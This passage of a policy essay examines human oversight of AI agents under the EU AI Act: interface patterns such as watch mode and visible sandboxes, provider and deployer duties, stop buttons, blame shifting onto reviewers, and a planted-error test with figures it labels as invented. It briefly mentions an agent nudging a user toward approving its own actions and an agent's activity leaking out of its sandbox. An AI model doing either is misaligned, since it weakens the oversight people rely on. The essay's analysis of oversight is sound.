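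| Watch mode | ChatGPT agent stops taking its regular screenshots while the user supervises it on a sensitive site | She may be present without paying attention |
| Custom rules | In the programming tool Cursor, the user's rules override a setting that lets the agent approve its own actions | Rules can be ambiguous, and the agent may nudge her towards approval |
| Memory that users can inspect and edit | Gumbo, a prototype that learns about a user from her computer activity, lets her correct its record of her | Companies can hide the controls deep in a menu |
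| Visible sandboxes | Operator works in a separate virtual browser | A poor measure of the sandbox's condition may give false reassurance |

The study shows that designers can build these features, but it didn't test whether any of them helps users catch mistakes. Feng and colleagues recommend testing how a rule affects users, because interface rules can backfire. Europe's privacy law led to consent banners that many people dismiss unread, and a law requiring more permission prompts could add to approval fatigue.

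The researchers would first regulate the features that companies have least commercial reason to offer. Many companies already show an agent's steps because customers find this useful. Few show the condition of the sandbox, such as its age and any signs that the agent's activity has leaked out of it, so the researchers would require that early. They would eventually regulate the popular features too, because a company might otherwise remove one for convenience or after an experiment on its customers. That worry is realistic, given that Anthropic shortened its display of models' reasoning within a few months.

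Starting where companies have the least incentive makes sense, but all six patterns serve the person using the agent. The list lacks a way for outsiders to complain. Such a process probably does even less to attract customers than a sandbox display, and Shi and DiFranzo's audit found hardly any clear descriptions of one. Feng and colleagues examined screens made for users, so they were unlikely to find this pattern. A regulator that follows their advice should add it to the list, since the companion will never see the passenger's screen.

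### Company duties and interface rules compared

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's division of duties between provider and deployer will produce real oversight of agents. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. But they think the deployer is not clearly obliged to carry out complex measures, since its monitoring duty amounts to watching the system and suspending it if a risk appears.

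That reading may be too pessimistic. Article 26 requires deployers to take steps to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions. They may organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to imply that they will implement those measures. If the instructions for the hiring agent require a recruiter to check every rejection, an employer would struggle to justify skipping the check. But this depends on the provider writing a specific instruction.

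Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is harder to answer. The article requires that a person be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. If a hiring agent has already sent 300 rejections, the button can only prevent further ones, and nobody may be able to reverse the 300 once other candidates have accepted the jobs. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the provider may not know enough about a model it bought from another company to explain the agent's behaviour. The makers of the agent's tools may have few duties under the Act.

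An interface rule avoids some of these problems. It could apply to any agent that spends money or sends messages, including one that books flights, and an inspector could check the product by using it. But only duties on companies could make the model's maker disclose known faults to the company that built the agent, or make an employer hire enough reviewers.

The two approaches can work together. Article 14 already mentions "human-machine interface tools" without saying which ones, and technical standards could specify tested versions of the six patterns. Gardhouse and colleagues also want regulators to examine the tools, permissions and interfaces around the model as well as the model itself. Enforcement would be a problem under either approach, because most providers will assess their own compliance and the EU's AI Office had only about 125 staff in late 2025, working on much more than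 agents.

### When a duty to oversee shifts the blame

A law that relies on human oversight can leave overseers blamed for failures they could not prevent. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that the Act relies on people to reduce risks without evidence that their oversight works. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes left end users to manage risks, which works badly when those users have little practical control. Shi and DiFranzo fear that making an agent's actions visible can also shift responsibility to users, if they have to find and prove its errors when it is too late to intervene.

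Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act bind the provider and the deployer, not the recruiter who reviews the hiring agent's rejections. Her employer must ensure that she has the competence, training, authority and support she needs. But the employer's proof of compliance can also be used against her. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says good evidence of oversight includes a named reviewer, her decision-making authority and what should trigger her intervention. After a wrongful rejection, the same evidence would show that she could have stopped it and didn't, which makes her an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone.

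A recruiter who has to review 400 rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but Article 26 gives no figure.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from how people delegate, oversee and repair the work. For example, a log entry that reads "approved, 2:14 p.m." doesn't show that the application failed to load, or that it was the reviewer's 300th that day. Recording such details could protect the reviewer, but it would also let her employer monitor her more closely.

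To avoid shifting blame, a rule would have to measure what overseers actually achieve under normal working conditions. An employer could adapt the planted-error test that Mitchell and colleagues propose, using copies of old applications so that no real candidate suffers, and follow what happens to each error. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Errors that get this far | Who could improve the result |
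|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an error | 100 | The provider |
| The recruiter receives the information she needs to see it | 90 | The provider |
| She recognises it | 36 | The provider, with a better display; the employer, with training and more time |
| She stops it before the rejection goes out | 27 | Whoever sets the delay before sending |

This system has a log, a competent reviewer and a stop button, but 73 of the 100 errors get through. In 19 of those cases, the recruiter either never received the information or recognised the error too late, so being more careful would not have helped. She might have caught some of the other 54, but someone would have to repeat the test with fewer applications to show how many she missed for lack of time.

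Such a test would give a small company only a rough estimate. If the company plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 54 percent. A company could also improve its score by planting obvious errors, so someone outside the company should choose the errors. Feng and colleagues already want government institutes and independent evaluators to check that required interface features work as expected, and those evaluators could also test the people using those features.

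According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy in their instructions. A similar rule could require providers to declare what share of errors reviewers caught in tests and how many cases the reviewers handled per hour. If the employer then gave its recruiter twice as many cases per hour, the employer would be responsible for the errors she missed because of the workload. If the provider had tested reviewers only on easy cases, it would share the responsibility.

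A company that offers an agent to consumers would have to test its permission prompts on ordinary users. A court could then use the results to decide how strongly a customer's click shows that she accepted a risk.
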